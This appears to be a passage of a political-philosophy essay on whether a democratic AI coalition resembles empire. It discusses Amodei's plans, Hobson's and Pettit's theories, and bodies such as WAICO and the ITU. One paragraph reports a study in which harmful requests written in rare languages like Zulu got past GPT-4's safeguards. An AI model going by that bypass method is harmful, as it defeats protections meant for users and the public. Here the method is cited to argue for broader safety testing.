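The coalition's defenders can reply that sharing early may arm dangerous states. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A model is even harder to control than a chip, because nobody can recall it once it has been copied. The recipient's government may also change. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in 1967, when the Shah was an ally, and Iran still had it after the 1979 revolution.

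This is a strong argument against sharing the coalition's best models and chips now. India's test shows what can go wrong when the conditions are vague and nobody inspects. But it is a weak reason to delay sharing a malaria vaccine, which is no use as a weapon. Tegmark thinks controllable AI tools built for specific tasks can do nearly everything people want from AI. If he is right, most of the benefits could spread long before anyone had to share the most dangerous systems.

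Access through a cloud service lies between these cases. The supplier can watch for misuse and cut off a customer who tries to design a pathogen. This control makes early access safer but the promise to share much weaker. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies operated. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a Singapore customer with a Chinese parent company lost access because an American company changed its rules.

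Sharing power could sometimes reduce the danger. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that sharing benefits, and even some power over the most capable systems, can help rival countries cooperate. A country with a real say over how the United States used its AI would have less reason to build a rival system. Giving a country a vote doesn't show it how to make a weapon, although a hostile member could use its vote to obstruct the coalition's defence. A coalition could therefore let new members vote on medical and economic uses of AI before military ones.

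Even where countries have to meet conditions first, the coalition can publish those conditions now and say what a country will get for meeting them. Amodei's argument for denying chips to China suggests a time limit. He expects China to remain several years behind in making advanced chips, and thinks the critical period for building powerful AI will very likely fall within those years. A restriction based on this argument could expire when the critical period ends, unless the coalition showed a new reason for it. It could expire much sooner for a country like Kenya, which is not a rival.

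AI may become more dangerous with every generation, so the leading members may always have a new reason to put off sharing it. A fixed delay would partly solve this. For example, any country that passed its inspections could have the right to use each model eighteen months after the leading members began using it, unless the independent panel found that the model was still too dangerous to share. The leading members would stay ahead, but they could not lengthen the delay at will. Eighteen months may be too long if AI improves as fast as Amodei expects.

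## Receiving benefits and having a say

A country that received every new model eighteen months late, as promised, would still have had no say in the length of the delay. The coalition would be treating it as a beneficiary of rules that others made.

Having a say matters even when the benefits are generous, because people who help to write rules bring knowledge that others lack. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help with harmful tasks. It nearly always refused when asked in English, but when they made the same requests in a few languages that appear rarely online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, they got past its safeguards 79% of the time. Testers who spoke Zulu would probably have found the problem before the model's release.

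### Hobson's three conditions

J. A. Hobson, in *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), asked when one country may interfere in the government of another. Hobson was an English economist, best known for blaming empire on financiers who wanted somewhere to invest. But he did not think all interference was wrong. If governments stayed out, he argued, slavers, arms dealers and concession hunters would move in with nobody to control them. He set three conditions:

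1. The interference must serve the safety and progress of the whole world, not the special interest of the country that interferes.
2. It must improve the condition of the people it affects.
3. A body representing "civilised humanity", not the interfering country, must judge whether it meets the first two conditions.

Imperialists readily accepted the first two. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, said that British rule was justified only if it made the people under it happier and more prosperous. But the British decided for themselves whether it did. Hobson pointed out that a real trustee must represent everyone with an interest in the property and answer to a court. He thought that until an international council could appoint such trustees, an empire that claimed to hold a people in trust was committing "an impudent act of self-assertion".

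This third condition matters most for a coalition that selects its own members. The founding democracies in Amodei's plan would choose one another, write the standards and, unless they appointed somebody else, judge whether applicants met them. Every later member would be a country that had already accepted the standards. The coalition could therefore grow to a hundred members, which would look like approval of the standards, without giving a vote to any government that thought they were wrong.

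Hobson's condition doesn't cover everything a coalition might do. He was writing about governing people by force, and a country needs no council's permission to defend itself or to refuse to arm a rival. The condition becomes relevant when the coalition withholds AI from a harmless country until that country changes its laws, and justifies this as good for the country or the world.

Hobson gave the people affected no seat on his council. He used "civilised humanity" to mean the great powers, and he called the peoples they ruled "lower races". *Hobson on White Parasitism and Its Solutions* notes that scholars still disagree about whether he was a liberal imperialist. He did see that a council of powers might turn into "a self-chosen oligarchy among the nations" and live off everyone else.

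The League of Nations tried something like his third condition after the First World War. It handed former German and Ottoman territories to countries such as Britain, France and South Africa, and a commission of experts questioned these governments every year. In 1922 South African troops and aircraft attacked the Bondelswarts, a people in what is now Namibia who had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. The commission criticised South Africa but could not visit the territory or take it away. The territory's inhabitants could send petitions only through the government they were complaining about.

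The United Nations gave the people affected more of a say. Half the countries on its Trusteeship Council ran no trust territories, and the council sent missions to the territories and heard petitioners in person. One mission recommended that Tanganyika, which Britain ran, should govern itself within 20 to 25 years. In 1955 the nationalist leader Julius Nyerere went to New York to argue his country's case, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961. Nyerere's party did the most to win independence, but Britain could no longer be the only judge of when the country was ready for it.

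### Ryan's criticism of Amodei's plan

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, made a similar objection to Amodei's June 2026 essay. He noted that it mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits the coalition might choose to hand out. Yet many developing countries are especially exposed to the dangers Amodei describes, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their cyberdefences are weak. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. To control such risks, the coalition would need to see what was happening in countries it had left out, and those countries would have to follow rules they had not helped to write.

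Ryan is right about the wording, since Amodei mentions developing countries only under the goal of sharing benefits. But a poorer democracy such as Ghana could join under Amodei's plan, and if it were a founder, it would help write the standards. The criticism is much stronger if Ghana joins five years later, when the standards already exist.

Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly should begin work on how to verify what developers of the most advanced AI are doing, before the next big jump in capability.
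- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Experts in arms control should help to design checks that work between rivals who do not trust each other.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

The first step would need only enough votes in the General Assembly. A coalition could take the second by itself. As a small precedent, Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, and in 2025 members tested models in Swahili and nine other languages. The fourth step is much harder, because the US government would have to let foreigners stop an American company from releasing a model.

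Ryan uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent because its negotiators designed it for rivals as well as friends. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and presented identical drafts in August 1967. But other countries improved it, including Mexico, whose proposals shaped the articles on sharing peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament. The disarmament article had no deadline, so Mexico's proposals did not get the warheads dismantled, but they gave the other countries a stronger promise to cite.

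### Whether universal bodies are too slow

Defenders of the coalition can reply that the world cannot wait for a universal body. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be a year or two away. The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and the negotiators made concessions to reach consensus. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the international lawyer Magliveras reported in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it.

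Most of the countries that negotiated that convention were democracies, and its preamble offers cooperation to other states that "share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). So a coalition of like-minded countries could also miss Amodei's deadline if it wanted binding law. Talks that included China and Russia would probably take even longer.

Another objection is that autocracies could block or cheat a universal body. The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol to add inspections. Ryan cites its collapse in 2001 as the main evidence against his own position. But it was the United States that rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories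 without catching cheats. The episode therefore only weakly supports the claim that autocracies are the main obstacle, though it is good evidence that verification is difficult.

Ryan concludes that governments should start working on verification earlier. That is sensible, but it leaves open what they should do until the work succeeds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent. Governments negotiated it for more than a decade, but it has inspectors and nearly every country has joined. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018, despite Russian opposition, they voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A universal body can therefore act against autocracies if its rules allow voting. The same rules could let a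 majority overrule the United States, which may be one reason for Washington to avoid them.

### What other countries can join now

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state and held its first session in July 2026.

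Neither body deals with military AI or can make binding rules, and Magliveras says that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. Kenya, as a state, has a seat only in the dialogue, which decides very little.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, and others including Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Kenya also signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran.

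The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 country or European Union member signed in July. China has since invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The Commission had already signed up to Pax Silica on behalf of the EU.

By late November WAICO had 38 signatories, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Its legal status is less clear, because the effective date Klerk.ru gives, 26 November, may apply only to Russia. Members have already held their first summit, in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

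According to Magliveras, the organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its jobs include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source software. Every member has a seat on its Council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision against the other eight.

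### The same questions for China's offer

Xi Jinping said that China had created WAICO to answer the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He was claiming to act for other countries' good, so he should face the same questions as Amodei.

On paper, China's offer has better terms for membership, voting and exit than the proposal in Amodei's essay. Any state may apply, though the Council has to approve each application. China can lose a vote, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Amodei's essay has no rules for voting or leaving.

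But the Council controls little that its members need. Chinese companies own the Chinese models, the Chinese government decides what they may export, and neither has to obey the Council. Intelsat's members, by contrast, had votes in an organisation that owned the satellites. WAICO's published aims include no fixed amount of computing power for anyone, and China, which is short of advanced chips, has few to give away. Like the seven coalition texts, WAICO's aims set no date by which poorer countries should have caught up.

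China would have a lot of influence even when it lost a vote. It hosts the headquarters and has by far the largest AI industry of any member. Companies may help fund the organisation with the Council's approval, so a supplier such as Huawei could fund the body that coordinates its customers' standards. The Business Times argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. If ministries in Laos and Zambia build their systems on Chinese standards, switching to others later will be expensive. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will get real pluralism or simply adopt China-led standards.

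WAICO also has no entry standards, so it does not judge how its members govern. But Sudan and Myanmar, whose armed forces have attacked their own civilians, are both on SESEC's list. Giving a military government a vote does not help the civilians it attacks. They would gain more from Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression, if anyone enforced it, even though they would have had no part in writing it. Limiting AI to civilian uses may not help them either, because police surveillance can count as civilian.

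UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His presence gave the organisation some standing, but it does not satisfy Hobson's third condition, because the UN does not supervise WAICO. Magliveras expects that WAICO's work might instead become a basis for any UN agreement.

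### What governments outside the two powers want

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge". He wanted governments to regulate it together, with a seat for every state. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, emphasized access more. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest in the Global South. That April, about fifty African countries backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

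Two of WAICO's signatories, Kazakhstan and Iran, have also said what they like about it. Xinhua reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading organisation in the field. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures". Iran is under American sanctions, so its view of export controls is not neutral.

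The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI imported from the West often fits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Access alone would not meet her objection, which would apply whether the systems were donated or sold, and whether they were American or Chinese.

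A few speeches suggest that many governments want both AI and a vote, though they cannot show what billions of people want. The governments' choices also suggest this. Brazil joined WAICO, India joined Pax Silica, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the American-launched testing network. Other middle powers have similarly avoided committing to one side. A Kenyan health minister who needs a working diagnostic tool this year may reasonably care more about its price than about a seat on a council, but the seat becomes more valuable later, when the supplier wants to change the price.

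### Three designs compared

A democratic AI coalition could stay closed, give some seats to outsiders, or hand certain decisions to a body that every country can join. Each design has a rough precedent.

| | Closed coalition | Coalition with outside seats | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Members | Members and representatives of non-members | Every state |
| Who verifies | Members' own agencies | Inspectors whom both groups appoint | An international inspectorate |
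| Who can be overruled | Outsiders, and in practice small members | Members, if outsiders have enough votes | Any state on paper, though a strong one may ignore the result |
| Precedent | Financial Action Task Force | The Montreal Protocol's fund | International Telecommunication Union |

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, has about forty members but sets rules against money laundering for some 200 countries and territories. In February 2024 it put Kenya, which is not a member, on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. A 2021 IMF study estimated that a listing reduces foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. A closed group can also apply its rules to its own members. The task force has listed some of them, including Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States.

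The Montreal Protocol of 1987 initially resembled Amodei's plan. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. China and India still refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and a disputed decision needs a majority in each group. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol.

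China and India got these terms because their new refrigerators could have undone everyone else's work. Kenya has less to bargain with, but Ryan's point about verification suggests that it has some leverage. The coalition would need the Kenyan government's help to find out what rented data centres in Africa are doing, or to trace a cyberattack that passed through Nairobi.

Outsiders' influence depends heavily on how many seats they hold. Suppose a council has 30 votes and needs 20 to make a decision. If the coalition has 20 votes and outsiders have 10, the outsiders can object but cannot block a decision. If one vote shifts from the coalition to the outsiders, the coalition has 19 and needs at least one outside vote. If the council also required a majority in each group, as the Montreal fund does, the coalition would need six of the eleven outside votes.

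The International Telecommunication Union, which manages the world's radio frequencies, gives every country a vote in electing its 48-member council. In November 2026 they elected 13 members from Africa, 13 from Asia and Australasia, 9 from the Americas, 8 from Western Europe and 5 from Eastern Europe and northern Asia, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). A separate elected board of twelve considers appeals in disputes over the use of radio frequencies. Even a great power can be voted off the council, as Russia was in 2022, and Russia is not on the new one.

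Countries mostly follow the International Telecommunication Union's rules because they all suffer when radio signals interfere with one another. By contrast, a country that broke an AI rule might gain a lead over the others. The UN General Assembly could appoint its scientific panel despite American opposition, but it could not make American laboratories admit the panel.

Different decisions could go to different bodies. A closed group is best for military planning, which needs secrecy and speed. Countries outside the coalition could share control over the conditions for buying AI, because those conditions bind them. As many countries as possible should help establish a taboo on the worst uses of AI, since coalition members may be tempted to break it too.

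Deciding who should inspect the most dangerous models is harder. Other countries would want their own inspectors in American laboratories, and the US government would fear that some of them were spies. As a compromise, inspectors from several countries could run agreed tests on the developer's premises and take away only the results. Kenya would then have to trust the tests, which it could help choose, rather than the company.

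## Superiority without conquest: how far the proposals differ from empire

Britain could rule Kenya because it had better weapons than the people who lived there. The coalition's supporters also want better weapons than anyone else, but they do not want to conquer anyone. Outside inspectors could tell Kenya whether an American model is safe to use in its hospitals, but they could not stop the United States from using another model to run its drones.

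### What the coalition would not do

In 1930 a Kenyan man could not own farmland in the highlands that Britain had reserved for Europeans, and he had to carry an identity pass, often in a metal case around his neck. Nobody who supports the coalition proposes anything like this. Their plans differ from empire in at least six ways:

- The coalition would annex no territory.
- It would not govern foreign peoples. Its officials would not tax Kenyans, try them in court or choose their leaders.
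- Its supporters do not claim that any people is incapable of freedom. Amodei says he greatly admires the Chinese people and supports the dissidents among them.
- Its main stated purpose is defensive. It is meant to be strong enough that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage its members.
- Its main rival is a great power. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, while most of the people Britain conquered in East Africa had no modern weapons.
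- Under Amodei's 2026 proposals, members would limit their own use of AI, including their use of autonomous weapons.

The difference over freedom matters most, because Mill's case for despotism in India depended on his view of freedom. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei comes close to Mill's worry when he fears that the people least able to make good decisions may refuse the AI that would help them make better ones. But unlike Mill, he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce such people for their own good.

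The defensive purpose is less clear-cut. In the same essay, Amodei says he wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives so that authoritarians can't overpower them. He also wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, which may be admirable but is not self-defence.

China is stronger than the colonized societies were, but that difference would matter less if the coalition succeeded. China can resist pressure today because it is nearly as advanced as the United States, and the coalition would try to leave it far behind.

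### Defending, containing and weakening

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In January 2026 he wrote that a predominant coalition could defend itself against autocracies and "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

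These aims need different amounts of power. Taiwan can defend itself if it can sink an invasion fleet. Containing China would mean stopping it from expanding anywhere, as the United States tried to do with the Soviet Union. Limiting what the Chinese police do in Xinjiang would mean intervening inside a nuclear-armed state, and no country has ever had enough military power to do that safely.

Secret services have often tried to weaken governments from within, with poor results. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and finds that most failed. Some of the successes turned out worse than the failures. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who had nationalised the oil industry, and the Shah then ruled as an autocrat for 25 years.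 Amodei wants to weaken autocracies, not governments like Mossadegh's, but he does not say who would approve such operations or what they could include.

Amodei's 2024 essay describes a milder method. He imagines everyone in a dictatorship carrying an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to organise the protests that brought down the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević in 2000. The government could neither block nor censor the adviser, and he thinks democracies would probably not need to spread propaganda. The Serbian movement took American money, but Serbs overthrew Milošević themselves. People who used such an adviser would also decide for themselves whether to rebel, so this method is much less like empire than sabotage by a foreign intelligence service is.

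### Why a kind master still wrongs his slave

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination explains why superiority might be wrong even if the coalition never misused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or an order she dislikes, but she is still unfree, because he could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him, so she has to keep him in a good mood.

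Interference does not dominate someone who controls it. In one of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. When he refuses you a drink tonight, he is following your instructions. A law can likewise interfere without dominating if the people who must obey it share control over how the government makes it.

Pettit extends the idea to countries. A people is not fully free if a foreign state could overrule its decisions whenever it liked, even if that state is a democracy with good intentions. On this view, the liberal empires did wrong even when they governed well. A coalition with the same unchecked power over other countries would wrong them too, though probably much less than an empire that used its power to rule them.

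This argument is harder to apply to China, because Pettit gives states a full claim to non-domination only if they represent their people. Dominating a government the Chinese people did not elect would still wrong them, because a coalition able to overrule that government could also overrule any democracy that replaced it. The Chinese people would then be dominated by both Beijing and the coalition. The coalition could not excuse this by promising them freedom later, because they would be under its power in the meantime.

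Republicans have two main remedies, which Wood calls "reciprocal power" and "constitutional provision" in *Republican International Relations*. Reciprocal power means that each side is strong enough to deter the other, as when a slave gets a gun. Constitutional provision means that a higher authority protects the weaker side, as when a court frees the slave.

### Three kinds of lead

#### A lead of a few months

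A lead of a few months, roughly what the United States has now, would not let the coalition dominate China. China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Chinese engineers would match most American advances before the Pentagon could build enough weapons that used them. The lead would also change little for Kenya, which the United States could already defeat without AI.

But how much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose some military capability doubles every year. A country with a six-month lead is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A coalition could therefore come to dominate China even if its lead stayed at six months.

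#### A lead that disables nuclear deterrence

Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He cites these dangers as reasons to keep autocracies from getting ahead, and says that nuclear-armed democracies should protect their deterrents. But if American AI could do these things, China would lack a reliable deterrent.

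Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 300 missiles and the United States has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be only about 5%. Even at 99.9%, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one survived. These odds hold only if each missile's survival is independent of the others. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might stop all of them at once.

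AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without affecting the missiles themselves. Amodei points out that a country facing conquest by a swarm of drones might be unwilling to start a nuclear war to stop it, and that the attacker might guess this. If the two sides disagreed about how well deterrence still worked, one might take a risk that the other would not tolerate.

If the coalition could reliably disarm China, only the coalition's restraint would protect the Chinese people from attack. That would be an unusually clear case of domination among great powers. It would also go well beyond Amodei's "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no American president could safely attack them. Amodei does not say whether the superiority he wants would leave China's deterrent intact.

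#### A lead that several states hold jointly

Suppose instead that the United States, Japan, Britain and France share control of the coalition's most powerful weapons, and that each can veto their use. None of them could use those weapons to dominate the others. Countries outside the group would also be safer, because all four governments would have to agree to attack them.

However, the veto must cover the weapons themselves. During the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, NATO governments could object to targets, and France blocked some in Belgrade. But when several allies opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States invaded with its own forces and those of willing partners. A physical lock is harder to get around. For example, the American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 needed a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys.

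Even a perfect veto would leave outsiders dependent on other people's goodwill. A slave whose two owners each need the other's permission to beat her is safer than with one owner, but she is still a slave. The wartime Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over using the atomic bomb, and in July 1945 the British agreed to the bomb's use against Japan.

### Whether somebody has to be dominant

Amodei's main reply is that a balance of power may be impossible, because AI that improves itself could give the leader a runaway advantage. In that case, some power will dominate whatever the democracies do, and a democratic coalition with limits on its conduct would be the least bad choice.

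Wood's argument partly supports him. Wood sees practical and moral problems with reciprocal power, so he does not expect an arms race to free anyone from domination. But he concludes that we should work towards a global state with a constitution that protects everyone. Many people would find that alarming too. Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". Dissidents would also have no foreign country to flee to.

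If AI does give one power a permanent lead, Pettit should prefer a constrained coalition to an unconstrained Chinese government, because effective constraints reduce domination. But the coalition's supporters would have to show that its constraints would still work once nobody outside it could enforce them. If AI does not create such a lead, the democracies can't justify seeking predominance by saying that somebody was bound to have it.

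### Whether power alone is a wrong

Critics of Pettit think he pays too much attention to what powerful people could do and too little to what they are likely to do. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is born into a village and is strong enough to subdue everyone in it. He has no wish to do so, and goes to live alone in a cave. It seems odd to say that he has made the villagers unfree.

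A coalition with superior AI would be in a position similar to that of every great power. The United States could have conquered Canada at any time in the past century, yet Canadians ran their own country and criticised Washington freely. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. Its monopoly did not even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. A country that can destroy another cannot necessarily control it. The United States had an enormous technological advantage in Afghanistan, but the war ended in 2021 with the Taliban back in power.

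These are good reasons not to call every inequality of power a wrong, but unused power can still change how people live. Finland stayed independent after the Second World War and kept its elections, but its politicians and publishers avoided offending the neighboring Soviet Union. In 1974 the Finnish publisher Tammi declined to bring out Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, an account of the Soviet prison camps, so the book was harder for Finns to get.

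Canada's experience also shows why goodwill may not be enough. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump said he would use "economic force" to make Canada an American state. Canada was no weaker than before, but Americans had elected a president with different intentions, and Pettit says free people should not have to fear that kind of change.

It makes sense to judge a great power not only by what it is likely to do, but also by how much harm it could do, what it would lose by doing so, and who could stop it. From a small country's point of view, the United States already does badly on the first of these last three tests, and AI superiority could make it do worse on the other two. Drones would make attacking less politically damaging, and with a lead over every rival, even the countries most able to resist the United States could no longer stop it.

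### Whether a single dominant power would bring peace

Some critics object that predominance would defeat its own aims because a unipolar world, one with a single dominant power, is unstable. Other countries may combine against the leader. A rising power may fight to change rules it had no part in making, as some scholars think Germany did in 1914. A leader that expects its advantage to be brief also has a reason to use it while it lasts.

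Political scientists have argued since the Soviet Union collapsed about whether American dominance keeps the peace. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it did, because the United States was too far ahead for anyone to challenge. Nuno Monteiro replied in 2011 that American dominance prevented wars between great powers but not wars between the United States and weaker countries that defied it. He pointed out that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the time the country had spent at war.

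Both may be right about the 1990s and 2000s. A coalition with a huge lead in AI might make a war with China less likely and small wars more likely. That would benefit Americans and Chinese, but a government like Iran's, or people living near one of its drone factories, would have more to fear.

The early stages would probably be the most dangerous, because China would still have its nuclear deterrent and could see that it might lose it. If China followed the doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction, it would secretly sabotage the leading project's training runs and, if that failed, perhaps bomb the project's data centres. That could start a war, especially if one side mistook an ordinary data centre for part of a bid for dominance.

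A lead in AI would not automatically give a coalition control over other countries. At the height of its power in 1998, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. To decide how every country used AI, a coalition would need far more control than the United States had then. Persuasion and trade might be enough with most governments, but if some refused, the coalition might have to choose between threatening war and giving up.

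A balance of power is also dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If a balance of power carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be about 63%. Critics who call a unipolar world unstable therefore still have to show that a balance of power is safer.

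### Checks on the use of force

To answer Pettit's objection, a coalition would need checks that the people under its power could rely on even when its leaders wanted to ignore those checks. Amodei's two 2026 essays contain some such checks, but Anthropic's May paper contains none.

| Check | Whom it would protect | In Amodei's 2026 essays? |
|---|---|---|
| More people must cooperate before a drone army can act | Citizens, and foreigners threatened by a reckless leader | Yes, in outline |
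| A court or legal panel can switch autonomous weapons off | Citizens, and foreigners if the court will hear them | Yes, as a suggestion |
| No autonomous weapons in use at home | Citizens | Yes |
| The worst offensive uses count as crimes against humanity | Foreigners, if a court can try those responsible | Yes, but no court |
| Allies can veto an attack | Allies, and outsiders whom an ally wants to spare | No |
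| The coalition leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents alone | People in rival nuclear states | No |
| Outsiders can complain to an independent body | Outsiders | No |

The off switch is the most promising check that Amodei suggests. In June 2026 he proposed that autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation instead of carrying out every command. He also suggested training the AI systems to seek legitimate oversight. Drones built this way might not carry out an illegal attack even if a president ordered it.

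Foreigners would have trouble using it. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Khartoum that officials said was linked to chemical weapons and al-Qaeda. The owner denied this and sued. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the decision to attack was a political question that judges should not review. Unless Congress changed the law, a Sudanese or Kenyan victim of a drone attack could expect the same result.

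An international court would be more independent, but the United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court. Current Affairs criticises Amodei for never mentioning the United Nations in his January essay. The UN would be a weak check in its present form, because the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. An allied veto would be easier to create, since the allies could demand it in return for their chipmaking machines, money or bases. The veto would protect Kenya only if at least one ally was willing to use it on Kenya's behalf.

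Protecting rivals' nuclear deterrents would do most to stop the coalition from dominating another great power. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by strictly limiting American and Soviet missile defences, so each country stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A coalition could similarly agree with China not to use AI to hunt submarines or attack nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be hard to verify and easy to abandon. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

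Amodei would also have to give up something he wants, because a secure deterrent that protected the Chinese people from a foreign attack would also protect their government from being forced to stop persecuting the Uyghurs.
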